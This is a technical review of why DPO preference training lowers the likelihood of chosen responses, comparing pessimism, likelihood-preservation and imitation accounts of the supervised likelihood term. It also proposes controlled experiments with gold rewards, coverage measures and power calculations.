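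They tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, then training models with DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the chosen log-probability, while subsets with low scores produced a rise. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the change. These experiments are better evidence for the score than the theory, which treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and describes only the instantaneous rate of change.

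### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Researchers had blamed displacement on large datasets, long responses, limited model capacity and the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. To rule these out as necessary causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. They repeated the 100-step runs with up to ten prompts and dropped any run in which the loss ever increased. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement. Displacement occurred in models both with and without the supervised stage.

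| Model and preference | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained | Chosen token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none | up 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B, No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | other spellings of "no" up 0.84 |
| Gemma-2B, Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none | up 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B, No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | up 0.84 |
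| Llama-3-8B, Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | other spellings of "yes" up 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | up 0.86 |

The largest fall in the table, for Llama-3-8B, was benign. Nearly all the probability went to versions of "yes" that differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so the answer stayed the same. The falls that Razin and colleagues call catastrophic occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, which is consistent with their theory.

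The falls are smaller when measured from the start of training. The published figures give the largest drop between any two steps, and 0.99 was a peak reached during training. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B had risen by 0.53 on average, so it must have started at 0.47 or lower. In four of the six cases, the chosen token finished more likely than it began. The paper defines displacement by comparing probabilities before and after training, so these four cases don't qualify. The shift toward "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also brief: "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 other spellings of "no" had gained 0.99. These experiments show that a chosen response can lose probability while the training loss improves, even with no other data. They are weaker evidence that the drop in probability is lasting or harmful.

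Pessimism can also explain these cases. The tokens that gained probability were absent from the preference pair, although some had been labels for other prompts in the supervised stage. No comparison ranked "Yes" below "No", and the implicit reward of "Yes" rose anyway.

### How the likelihood term counters the fall

With the chosen response as the anchor, the rate of change becomes

$$k\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)+\lambda\,\|g_w\|^2.$$

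Razin and colleagues derive this for a single pair. The supervised term's contribution is never negative, whatever caused the chosen response's probability to fall. With this term, the chosen response loses probability only if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle/\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds $1+\lambda/k$, compared with a threshold of 1 in plain DPO.

At $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.005$, which is equivalent to a length-normalized weight of 1 on a 200-token response, the threshold starts at 1.1 and reaches about 2 once the implicit rewards of the pair differ by 3. The likelihood term is therefore weak early in training and stronger later, which suits it to countering a fall in likelihood that follows an initial rise.

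### The reasoning experiments

Much of the practical support for likelihood preservation comes from Pang and colleagues' experiments on grade-school math. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from the model and formed about ten pairs per problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 in total. They then trained on these pairs, starting from both the original chat model and a copy that had already had supervised training on the chosen solutions.

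| GSM8K accuracy | From the chat model | From the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| After DPO | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| After DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Supervised training added 9.6 points, and plain DPO then removed 4.9 of them. The log-probability of the chosen responses also fell more steeply when DPO started from the supervised model. DPO seems to have undone part of what the model learned in the supervised stage, and applying a supervised likelihood term throughout training seems to have prevented this.

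The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the supervised term helps because it adds a useful kind of training. Starting from the chat model, supervised training alone gains 9.6 points and DPO alone gains 6.2. Their sum, 15.8, is close to the 17.5 points gained with the combined loss. Supervised training and DPO may just complement each other, since supervised training alone raised the log-probability of rejected solutions almost as much as that of chosen ones, whereas the combined loss raised it for chosen solutions and lowered it for rejected ones.

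Displacement should do more harm in math than on open-ended questions. Few solutions to a math problem are correct, so Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. An open-ended question has many good answers, and probability can move between them harmlessly. This would explain why the likelihood term added 11 points for Pang and colleagues but had only small effects on the Zephyr chat models, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Pang and colleagues also sampled their pairs from the model being trained, which should give better coverage than responses from elsewhere. A large benefit under those conditions fits preservation slightly better than pessimism, although ten pairs per problem leave most possible solutions uncompared.

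### Later work on DPO's dynamics

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the unseen responses gained. *3D-Properties* attributes this to a gradient imbalance. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability grows very large, while the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. But DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and if each response has its own logit, training on a single pair cannot lower the chosen response's probability. The explanation works only if the two responses share tokens and patterns, which the paper also points out.

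Yan and colleagues also found less displacement when the network was initially likely to produce both responses. With a 13-billion-parameter model on math problems, DPO on the model's own responses raised the share of answers with top marks from 32.2% to 37.1%. DPO on responses from other sources lowered it to 26.8%. A 33-billion-parameter model improved slightly with either kind of data. Pessimism can also explain the smaller model's results, because a model's own responses cover what it is likely to produce.

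Training on one pair can also change the probabilities of responses in other pairs. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and another response of similar meaning became more likely. After a step on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning across the dataset. In the theory of Razin and colleagues, a second pair can lower the probability of the first pair's chosen response without contradicting that preference, by drawing probability toward its own chosen response. A larger dataset can therefore make displacement worse.

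The chosen log-probability on training pairs may also be a poor guide to how the model answers new prompts. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each DPO update into the push that raises chosen responses and the push that lowers rejected ones. They measured whether each push moved the model toward its answers at the end of training. On prompts from a different dataset, raising the chosen responses moved the model toward those final answers early in training. Later the roles reversed, and lowering the rejected responses did. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help DPO generalize. The likelihood term also raises chosen responses, so late in training it could change answers to unfamiliar prompts for better or worse.

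A supervised term does not guarantee good results even when it trains on correct responses. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained a small model only on problems it already solved every time, so every candidate response was correct. The paper compared DPO with a ranking loss that includes a supervised term on the top-ranked response. When the model ranked its own solutions, the ranking loss lowered GSM8K accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%, while DPO raised it to 69.3%. On long sums, the ranking loss did better than DPO. The two losses also differ in other ways, such as DPO's use of a reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervised term.

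### Does displacement cause the harm?

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in chosen likelihood to overoptimization. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of the embeddings. In their account, training on similar chosen and rejected responses lowers the likelihood of the chosen one, and the lost probability moves to other responses. This view has become common, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this displacement to similar pairs in its introduction.

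A response gains implicit reward exactly when it gains probability, so training curves cannot show whether the model overrated the response first or moved probability to it first. The loss cannot show this either. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, two models can improve the loss equally while moving probability to very different responses.

The CHES experiments support the geometric explanation, because subsets of equal size from the same dataset moved the chosen likelihood in opposite directions. However, similar pairs may also provide worse coverage. If the reward is linear in the embeddings, comparing two nearby responses reveals little about the reward. Using the second form of the CHES score, an experimenter could separate the two effects by holding the distance between $H_w$ and $H_l$ fixed and varying which of the two is larger. This would change the expected displacement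 but not this measure of information.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace a cause of falling likelihoods to the objective itself. The original RLHF problem penalizes changes to the probability of every possible response. They show that a modified problem, which penalizes changes only to responses in the data, leads to the same DPO loss. If some unseen response has a learned reward at least as high as those of the responses in the data, any solution to the modified problem gives every response in the data, including the chosen one, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its starting probability. This bound comes from the KL penalty's function $t\log t$, which is smallest at $t=1/e$.

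This result lies between the two accounts. Like Liu and colleagues' account, it requires an unseen response with a high learned reward, but that reward need not be mistaken. The result describes exact solutions and does not establish whether training reaches them.

It can also be correct for a chosen response's probability to fall. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and $\beta=0.25$. Even with unlimited comparisons of all three, the best policy under the KL penalty lowers the middle response from 0.45 to 0.36, because the best response rises to 0.59. The middle response is the chosen one whenever the data pair it with the worst. A likelihood term that raised its probability would make the policy worse, so the preservation explanation must be limited to harmful displacement rather than cover every fall.

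### Four predictions

These predictions are inferences from the mechanism, since no theorem gives the size of the benefit.

1. The benefit tracks the amount of harmful displacement. The relevant quantity is the probability that plain DPO moves from chosen responses to worse ones. The term should therefore help little when the probability goes to equally good responses, as it did for Llama-3-8B, or when the chosen responses gain probability without help, as on pairs with low CHES scores. Pessimism predicts a benefit even there if coverage is poor. When *Building Math Agents* reported that the term preserved likelihood but hurt performance, the preservation account must assume that the displacement in those runs was mostly harmless.

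2. The term needs anchors that are, or resemble, the chosen responses. An anchor with gradient $g_a$ changes the chosen log-probability at the rate $\lambda\langle g_w,g_a\rangle$, so an unrelated anchor does nothing for it, however well the data cover that anchor. Rejected responses are a complication. In a lone pair that suffers displacement, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, so anchoring on the rejected response raises the chosen one faster than anchoring on the chosen response itself. It raises the rejected response faster still, which narrows the gap between them. An experiment that compares anchors should therefore use pairs whose responses are dissimilar.

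3. Any other way of holding the chosen likelihood up works as well. Razin and colleagues show that giving the chosen log-probability more weight than the rejected one inside the loss also adds a positive multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$. DPO-Positive, a variant they discuss, adds extra weight only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty from which the DPO loss derives. If two methods keep the chosen likelihood equally high, they should give similar results, and adding the likelihood term to either should bring little more. The match may be imperfect, because a fixed chosen probability still leaves open how the model divides the rest.

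4. The benefit remains when the data cover every response. Full coverage determines the right rewards, but training still passes through shared parameters and usually stops before it reaches the exact solution. If similar pairs keep pulling chosen responses down in favor of worse ones, the term should still help. The best $\lambda$ also has no reason to fall as $1/\sqrt N$, and could even rise if extra pairs add to the displacement. When the model gathers new labels during training, the term should keep its positive sign for as long as harmful displacement continues.

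## Building a test bed with a known true reward

Both explanations make predictions about the true quality of a model's responses, but an ordinary preference dataset contains judgments only of the responses in its pairs. An experimenter can instead choose a scoring function, called the gold reward, and treat its scores as the true quality. The model learns only from the labels this function gives to the training pairs, but the experimenter can use the function to score any response from any stage of training.

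### The procedure

1. Choose the gold reward. It can be a reward model fitted to human comparisons, preferably larger than the model in training, or an automatic check of the answer in a task such as math.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and label the pair with the gold reward.
3. Train from the same starting point with plain DPO and with the combined loss, at several values of $\beta$, and save checkpoints throughout.
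4. At every checkpoint, sample fresh responses to held-out prompts, score them with the gold reward and estimate the KL divergence from the reference model.
5. Plot the gold reward against KL divergence and against training steps.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used much the same procedure on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with short summaries. The gold reward was an 8-billion-parameter model with 75.2% accuracy on held-out human preferences, and it labeled the pairs for a 3-billion-parameter model. The test still works when the gold reward sometimes disagrees with people, because the experiment defines it as the true reward. A greater worry is that a model may drift into odd text for which the gold score means little, but a second judge can catch this. When Nguyen and colleagues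 trained on dialogues, DPO with a length penalty beat the dataset's chosen responses 83.9% of the time according to a reward model, but only 58.0% according to GPT-4o mini.

The labels should be sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, because the pessimism theory assumes they are. A task with checkable answers breaks that assumption because the correct answer always wins, which implies an infinite reward gap. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduces the implied gap to $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

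The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own samples. Nguyen and colleagues add a correction to reduce noise. It should be $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1$, which averages to zero, but they print it as $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$. With the printed formula, a true divergence of 30 would give an expected estimate above $e^{30}$. Their plots show values near 30, so the error is probably only in the text.

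### Why a single score cannot show overoptimization

The true reward rises, peaks and then falls under overoptimization, so a single measurement at the end of training cannot reveal this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) documented it in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own summaries, and its judgments substituted for a gold reward.

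The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs with a small $\beta$ peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and overoptimized almost at once, while IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two losses. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a curve that other researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these results:

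$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For example, with $a=3$ and $b=1$, it peaks at $d=7.4$ and has the same height at $d=4$ and $d=11.4$. Two final checkpoints could therefore have the same score at KL divergences of 16 and 130, the first before the peak and the second well past it. Training statistics would not show which is which. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranks pairs.

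Scores on a public benchmark are also hard to interpret because its judge did not label the training pairs, so a falling score may only mean that the judge and the labelers use different criteria. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for the likelihood term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and found that 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0. This result helps in choosing a weight, but one score per finished model cannot show whether the term raised the peak score or only delayed the decline.

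The paper's best weight, 0.03, was probably applied to a length-normalized supervised loss, which would make it equal to a $\lambda$ of 0.00015 for a 200-token response. The paper capped its search at 0.5 because the two parts of the loss started out about equal at that weight. Since the DPO loss starts at 0.693, the supervised loss must have started near 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a total for a whole response.

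Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate against the fall in chosen log-probability on held-out data and found the same hump-shaped curve, with better summaries after a moderate fall and worse ones after a large fall. They had first trained the reference model on chosen responses, so its distribution was close to that of the chosen responses. When the two distributions are close, the average log-ratio of chosen responses is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, and almost any change to the model lowers it. Chosen likelihood and distance from the reference model were therefore nearly the same variable in these runs. The decline in win rate could have come from lost likelihood or from drift toward overrated responses, and the study had no runs with the likelihood term to help separate these explanations.

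### Three comparisons of remedies

Nguyen and colleagues did test the likelihood term, comparing it with plain DPO, a length penalty, their own method, IS-DPO, and the $\chi$PO loss of Huang and colleagues over two passes through the TL;DR data with three seeds. At $\beta=0.01$, the term did not prevent overoptimization. Every method except $\chi$PO and IS-DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. On two other datasets, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the term again did not help.

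| | Dialogues: reward model | Dialogues: GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

These results are evidence against the term as a general fix, but they don't favor either explanation of why it works when it does. The comparison varied $\beta$ but not the term's weight $\lambda$, which may have been wrong for these data. The published curves show only win rate and KL divergence, so we can't tell whether the chosen likelihood fell despite the term or held steady while the model got worse. The second outcome would be a serious problem for the preservation explanation.

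The success of IS-DPO is just as ambiguous. It weights the loss on each pair by the product of the two responses' ratios of trained to reference probability, up to a cap. Nguyen and colleagues designed these weights to imitate training on the model's own samples. But if both responses in a pair lose half their probability, the weight falls to a quarter, so the method also trains less on pairs that have undergone displacement. They liken this effect to early stopping.

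The VPO experiments of Cen and colleagues come closer to having a known true reward. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each question's correct answer with each of its wrong answers. They trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

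According to the appendix, the anchor responses were the correct answers, which were also the chosen responses. The prompt asked for a single letter, so the likelihood term amounted to ordinary training on the answer key. The term was also strong compared with DPO's gradient on the chosen log-probability, which starts at 0.05. Cen and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, which gives $\lambda=0.1$ if the code averages both parts of the loss over a batch. Plain supervised training might have produced the same steady accuracy, but the comparison covered only DPO, IPO and VPO.

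Missing comparisons are unlikely to explain DPO's decline on the training questions, because the pairs covered every answer the prompt allowed. Pessimism could still have helped on the test set, because uncertainty about new questions remains. Displacement could have moved probability to wrong letters or to text that was not a valid answer, and either would lower accuracy. Logging the probability of each letter and the total for all other text would have shown which happened.

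Cen and colleagues also ran a small simulation with ten possible responses, random true rewards and a separate logit for each response. The anchors were samples from the reference model. Averaged over 50 runs, the term consistently brought the policy closer to the best possible one. This is some evidence for pessimism, since separate logits rule out displacement through shared parameters. However, anchoring on the reference model pulls the policy back toward it, much as a larger $\beta$ would. The simulation kept $\beta$ at 1, so it didn't test whether raising $\beta$ would help as much.

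A method can also change both suspected causes at once. Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO, which divides $\beta$ by each response's ratio of trained to reference probability, so halving a response's probability doubles its $\beta$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes and tracked the chosen log-ratio and GPT-4 win rates. SquaredPO showed less displacement and more resistance to overoptimization than DPO. Because the two improvements occurred together, either could have caused the other, or the changing $\beta$ could have caused both.

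### What to record at each checkpoint

The first things to measure are the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. They should be stored token by token, because Im and colleagues found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the displacement. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the log-probability of the whole response drops by 6.2, about as much as if 200 tokens had each become 3% less likely. The same measurements are needed for the runs without the likelihood term, because if the chosen likelihood stays flat with the term, as in Yuan's experiment, there may have been no displacement to prevent.

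The pessimism explanation predicts that DPO overrates some of its own responses, so each fresh sample needs both an implicit and a gold reward. The average implicit reward over the model's own samples can't test this, because by definition it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model and rises as the model moves away, even if the responses get worse. Instead, each fresh sample can be paired with a reference sample for the same prompt. Their implicit rewards, $h_1$ for the fresh sample and $h_2$ for the reference sample, imply that the fresh one wins with probability $\sigma(h_1-h_2)$, and the gold reward gives the true probability. If the pessimism explanation is right, plain DPO should overestimate the fresh sample's chance of winning, especially for poorly covered responses, and the supervised likelihood term should reduce that error.

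Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every sequence, so they could see where lost probability goes. A recurrent network made three choices in a row, each from three options, and the training data held a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and the amount varied between DPO runs. A language model has too many possible responses to list, but fresh samples show where its probability is now. Comparing their likelihood under the current model and earlier checkpoints identifies which samples have gained probability, and their gold rewards show whether the shift was harmful.

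Coverage is the hardest quantity to measure. The theorem of Cen and colleagues suggests a practical proxy. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a vector of features, such as a hidden embedding from the frozen reference model, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi_w-\phi_l)(\phi_w-\phi_l)^\top$ over the $N$ labeled pairs. For a fresh response $y$,

$$u(y)=\sqrt{v^\top\big(\Sigma+\tfrac1N I\big)^{-1}v},\qquad v=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y_{\text{anchor}}).$$

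A large $u$ means that the response differs from the anchor in ways that the two responses in a labeled pair rarely differ. If no pair varies in the direction of $v$, then $u$ is $\sqrt N$ times the length of $v$. The formula assumes that the reward is linear in the features, so for a real model it can rank responses by coverage but can't reliably estimate the error in their rewards.

### Tuning, distance and length

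Adding a term to a loss adds a weight to tune, and gains from the extra tuning can be mistaken for gains from the term. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that the tuning procedure, including the range of values searched, is part of the method under comparison. This risk applies to comparisons between DPO and its variants. When Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of several methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse.

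Plain DPO should therefore get as many tuning runs as the combined loss, spread over $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point. In the ARC experiments, DPO would have looked much better if training had stopped at 1,000 steps. Choosing the best run also inflates its score. If five settings are equally good and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five will on average look 2.3 points better than it is. Repeating each method's winning setting with new seeds, and grading the new runs on prompts that weren't used to choose it, corrects for this.

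After the same number of training steps, two methods may have moved the model different distances from the reference model, so comparing their rewards at that point doesn't show which method improves the model more for a given amount of change. An experimenter should instead plot the highest gold reward that each method reaches at each KL divergence from the reference model, across all its settings. If the curves with and without the likelihood term coincide, a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping could achieve the same result as the term. If the curve with the term is higher, the term has improved the direction of training, and it makes sense to look for the mechanism behind that improvement.

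Length needs a separate check because DPO tends to make responses longer, and reward models and language-model judges often favor long ones. A likelihood term on the chosen responses pulls length back toward theirs, which could raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to pessimism or likelihood preservation. Comparing scores among responses of similar length, as well as across all responses, would reveal this effect. Length alone is unlikely to explain overoptimization, since a length penalty changed the curves of Rafailov and colleagues but they still rose and then fell.

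### Imitation as a third explanation

The term may also help without correcting a flaw in DPO. Chosen responses are usually good, and a model may improve simply by learning to reproduce them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of chosen responses matters far more than that of rejected ones. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen one from the second-worst to the best raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected one only varied the score between 33.6% and 36.5%.

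They also proved that one form of DPO is nearly the same as supervised training. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed but each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model. At the start of training, the DPO gradient for a pair is

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a model's own samples is zero, so the rejected part vanishes and only the supervised gradient on the chosen responses remains. For small $\beta$ this stays approximately true later in training, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pan and colleagues tested this result on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised training, using the best response to each prompt.

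| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval (following instructions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 74.3% | 46.8% |
| Supervised, on the best responses | 35.8% | 74.1% | 57.1% |
| DPO, best against fresh samples | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5% | 77.4% | 62.2% |

On AlpacaEval, supervised training alone produced 23.1 of the 23.8 points that ordinary DPO gained. It produced about two thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA and none of the gain on IFEval. A researcher who relied on AlpacaEval could easily conclude that the likelihood term had protected DPO when the term had only added some useful imitation.

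Two more training runs can test for this. One uses only supervised training on the chosen responses, and the other follows it with plain DPO. Both need the same tuning as the other methods and about as much compute. The experimenter should measure KL divergence from the original model in every run, because a supervised stage gives the later DPO stage a new reference model.

If supervised training followed by DPO matches the combined loss, imitation is enough to explain the benefit. Similarly, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO and ASFT, which normally include a supervised term in the loss, both did better with a separate supervised stage instead. In Pang and colleagues' math experiments, however, starting from a supervised model did not reproduce the term's gain. Such a shortfall would support preservation if the likelihood of the chosen responses fell during the DPO stage and the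 lost probability went to worse responses.

How much a model can gain from imitation depends on where the pairs come from. Copying the responses of stronger models, as in UltraFeedback, can bring a large improvement. If both responses come from the reference model and the labels contain no noise, each chosen response is the better of two samples. A model that imitated these responses perfectly would beat a fresh reference sample two times in three, at a KL divergence of only $\log 2-\tfrac12$, or 0.19. Noisy labels would lower that win rate. A win rate well above 67% against the reference model would therefore need more than imitation, which is another reason to sample the pairs from that model.

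### How many judgments and how many seeds

A test should be large enough to detect an effect of the size seen before, such as the 56% win rate for Zephyr-beta. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 56% from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, one needs

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.56\times0.44}\big)^2}{0.06^2}\approx 540$$

judgments. The 150 usable judgments in the Zephyr comparison gave only about a 31% chance. Halving the margin to 53% quadruples the requirement to about 2,180.

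That calculation applies when a judge compares the outputs of two models directly. Often the judge instead compares each model's outputs with a common baseline, such as the dataset's chosen responses, to see which model has the higher win rate. Both rates then have sampling error, so distinguishing 56% from 50% takes about 1,085 judgments per model, or 2,170 in all. The curves of Rafailov and colleagues are imprecise by that standard, since each point uses 256 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The hump is convincing because it recurs across many runs, but a difference of a few points between two of those runs could be sampling error.

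A gold reward makes it easier to evaluate larger samples. It also gives each response a score, which carries more information than a win or a loss. If the differences in score between two models on the same prompt follow a normal distribution, a 56% win rate corresponds to an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Testing that average takes about 345 prompts, compared with about 540 for testing the win rate. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the number of prompts matters more than the number of responses.

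More judgments make the comparison between one pair of trained models more precise, but they don't account for variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 points across three seeds on the dialogue data. Runs could vary more when $\beta$ is small and the model drifts far from the reference model. If win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and each model is tested on 1,000 prompts, detecting a 6-point difference with close to 80% power takes about four seeds per method. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about a dozen.

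## Varying how well the data cover the responses

The benefit of the likelihood term depends on how well the data cover the responses if the pessimism explanation is right, and on how much probability chosen responses lose to worse ones if the preservation explanation is right. Ordinary datasets rarely vary one without the other, so a test has to set them separately. The CHES score makes this possible because it uses hidden embeddings to predict which preference pairs will lower the chosen response's probability.

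### Crossing coverage with similarity

The central experiment uses four training sets with the same prompts and number of pairs. Two sets contain few comparisons involving the responses that a DPO-trained model tends to produce, and two contain many. At each level of coverage, one set has low CHES scores and the other has high ones. The experimenter trains one model with plain DPO and another with the combined loss on each set. The benefit of the likelihood term is the combined-loss model's gold reward minus the plain DPO model's, measured at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

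| Comparisons involving the model's likely responses | Low CHES scores | High CHES scores |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Pessimism: large benefit. Preservation: little | Both: large benefit |
| Many | Both: little benefit | Pessimism: little. Preservation: large benefit |

If the term only adds useful imitation, the benefit should be about the same in all four cells. The benefit could also appear only where comparisons are few and scores are high. That would happen if DPO pushes probability off the chosen responses and the lack of comparisons lets it move to bad ones. Averages over rows and columns would each show half of that benefit and suggest two separate mechanisms, so a report of the experiment should give all four values.

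The experimenter first runs a pilot, training with plain DPO on ordinary pairs and sampling from several checkpoints, to find out which responses a trained model tends to produce. In the low-coverage sets, both responses in every pair come from the reference model. In the high-coverage sets, half the pairs contain one pilot sample and one reference sample. Training on these new pairs will change what the model produces, so the experimenter should compute the coverage measure $u$ on samples from the final models. If $u$ barely differs between the two levels, the experimenter should run another round of the pilot.

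Similar responses usually have similar rewards, which makes their labels noisier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 38% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5 but only 12% when it is 2. If reward gaps aren't controlled, the high-CHES sets will therefore have more label noise, and the pessimism explanation would also predict a larger benefit from the likelihood term there. To prevent this, all four sets need the same distribution of gold-reward gaps. Their chosen responses also need the same average gold reward, so that imitating them is equally useful in each set.

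The experimenter can keep similar pairs from also lowering coverage by holding the distance between $H_w$ and $H_l$ fixed and varying only their magnitudes. If the squared distance is 10, squared magnitudes of 100 for the chosen response and 120 for the rejected one give a CHES score of 5, and swapping the magnitudes gives a score of −15.

The CHES score depends on which response won, so selecting pairs after labeling would distort the labels. A pair with one long response would tend to enter the high-CHES set only when the long response lost, and the model would learn that long responses are bad. It is safer to score each pair before drawing labels, as if the response with the higher gold reward had won, then sort the pairs by that score and keep every pair whatever its label. The better responses will still tend to be shorter in the high-CHES sets, so the analysis should also compare responses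 of similar length.

Adding comparisons can reduce displacement. If a bad response that would otherwise gain probability is the rejected response in some pair, DPO lowers its probability directly, and the probability lost by chosen responses can no longer move to it. This has happened if, in the plain DPO runs, chosen responses lose much less probability to worse ones in the high-coverage, high-CHES set than in the low-coverage, high-CHES set. Likelihood preservation then also predicts a small benefit from the supervised term in the high-coverage set, so results from that set can't distinguish the two explanations.

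With four seeds per method, the design needs 32 runs after tuning. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the benefits in the two disputed cells has a standard error of 2 points. If the term adds 6 points where it works, pessimism predicts a difference of +6 and preservation predicts −6, so 32 runs are enough to tell them apart.

### A rare comparison decided by chance

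*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) works out two small bandit problems in which poor coverage does harm. In a bandit problem, a policy chooses among a few options with fixed but unknown rewards. Here the options are three responses, A, B and C, each with its own logit between 0 and 1. On average, $N-1$ of the $N$ comparisons are between A and B, and one is between A and C.

In the first case, C is bad and wins by luck. A has a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. The data compare C exactly once with probability at least $1/e$, or 37%, and C beats A in 27% of comparisons, so the probability that C wins its only comparison is at least about 10%, however large $N$ is. Rashidinejad and Tian make the problem easier by fixing the logits of A and B at their best values, leaving only C's to learn. DPO still raises C's logit to the maximum, because the only comparison involving C favors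 it and nothing in the loss opposes the increase.

| Expected true reward | Starting model | DPO | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has reward 0, all responses start equally likely | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| B has reward 1, the starting model is already the best | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Unlike in the earlier three-response example, gradient descent on separate logits does raise the bad response here, because C appears in the data.

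The theorem says that DPO, IPO, χPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, each fail in at least one version of this case. It does not list DPO with the likelihood term, and the appendix does not analyze that loss here. The calculation is short. In the version where all responses start equally likely, the combined loss keeps C's logit at its minimum whenever

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{(2+e)\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta)}{N-2-e},\qquad N\ge5.$$

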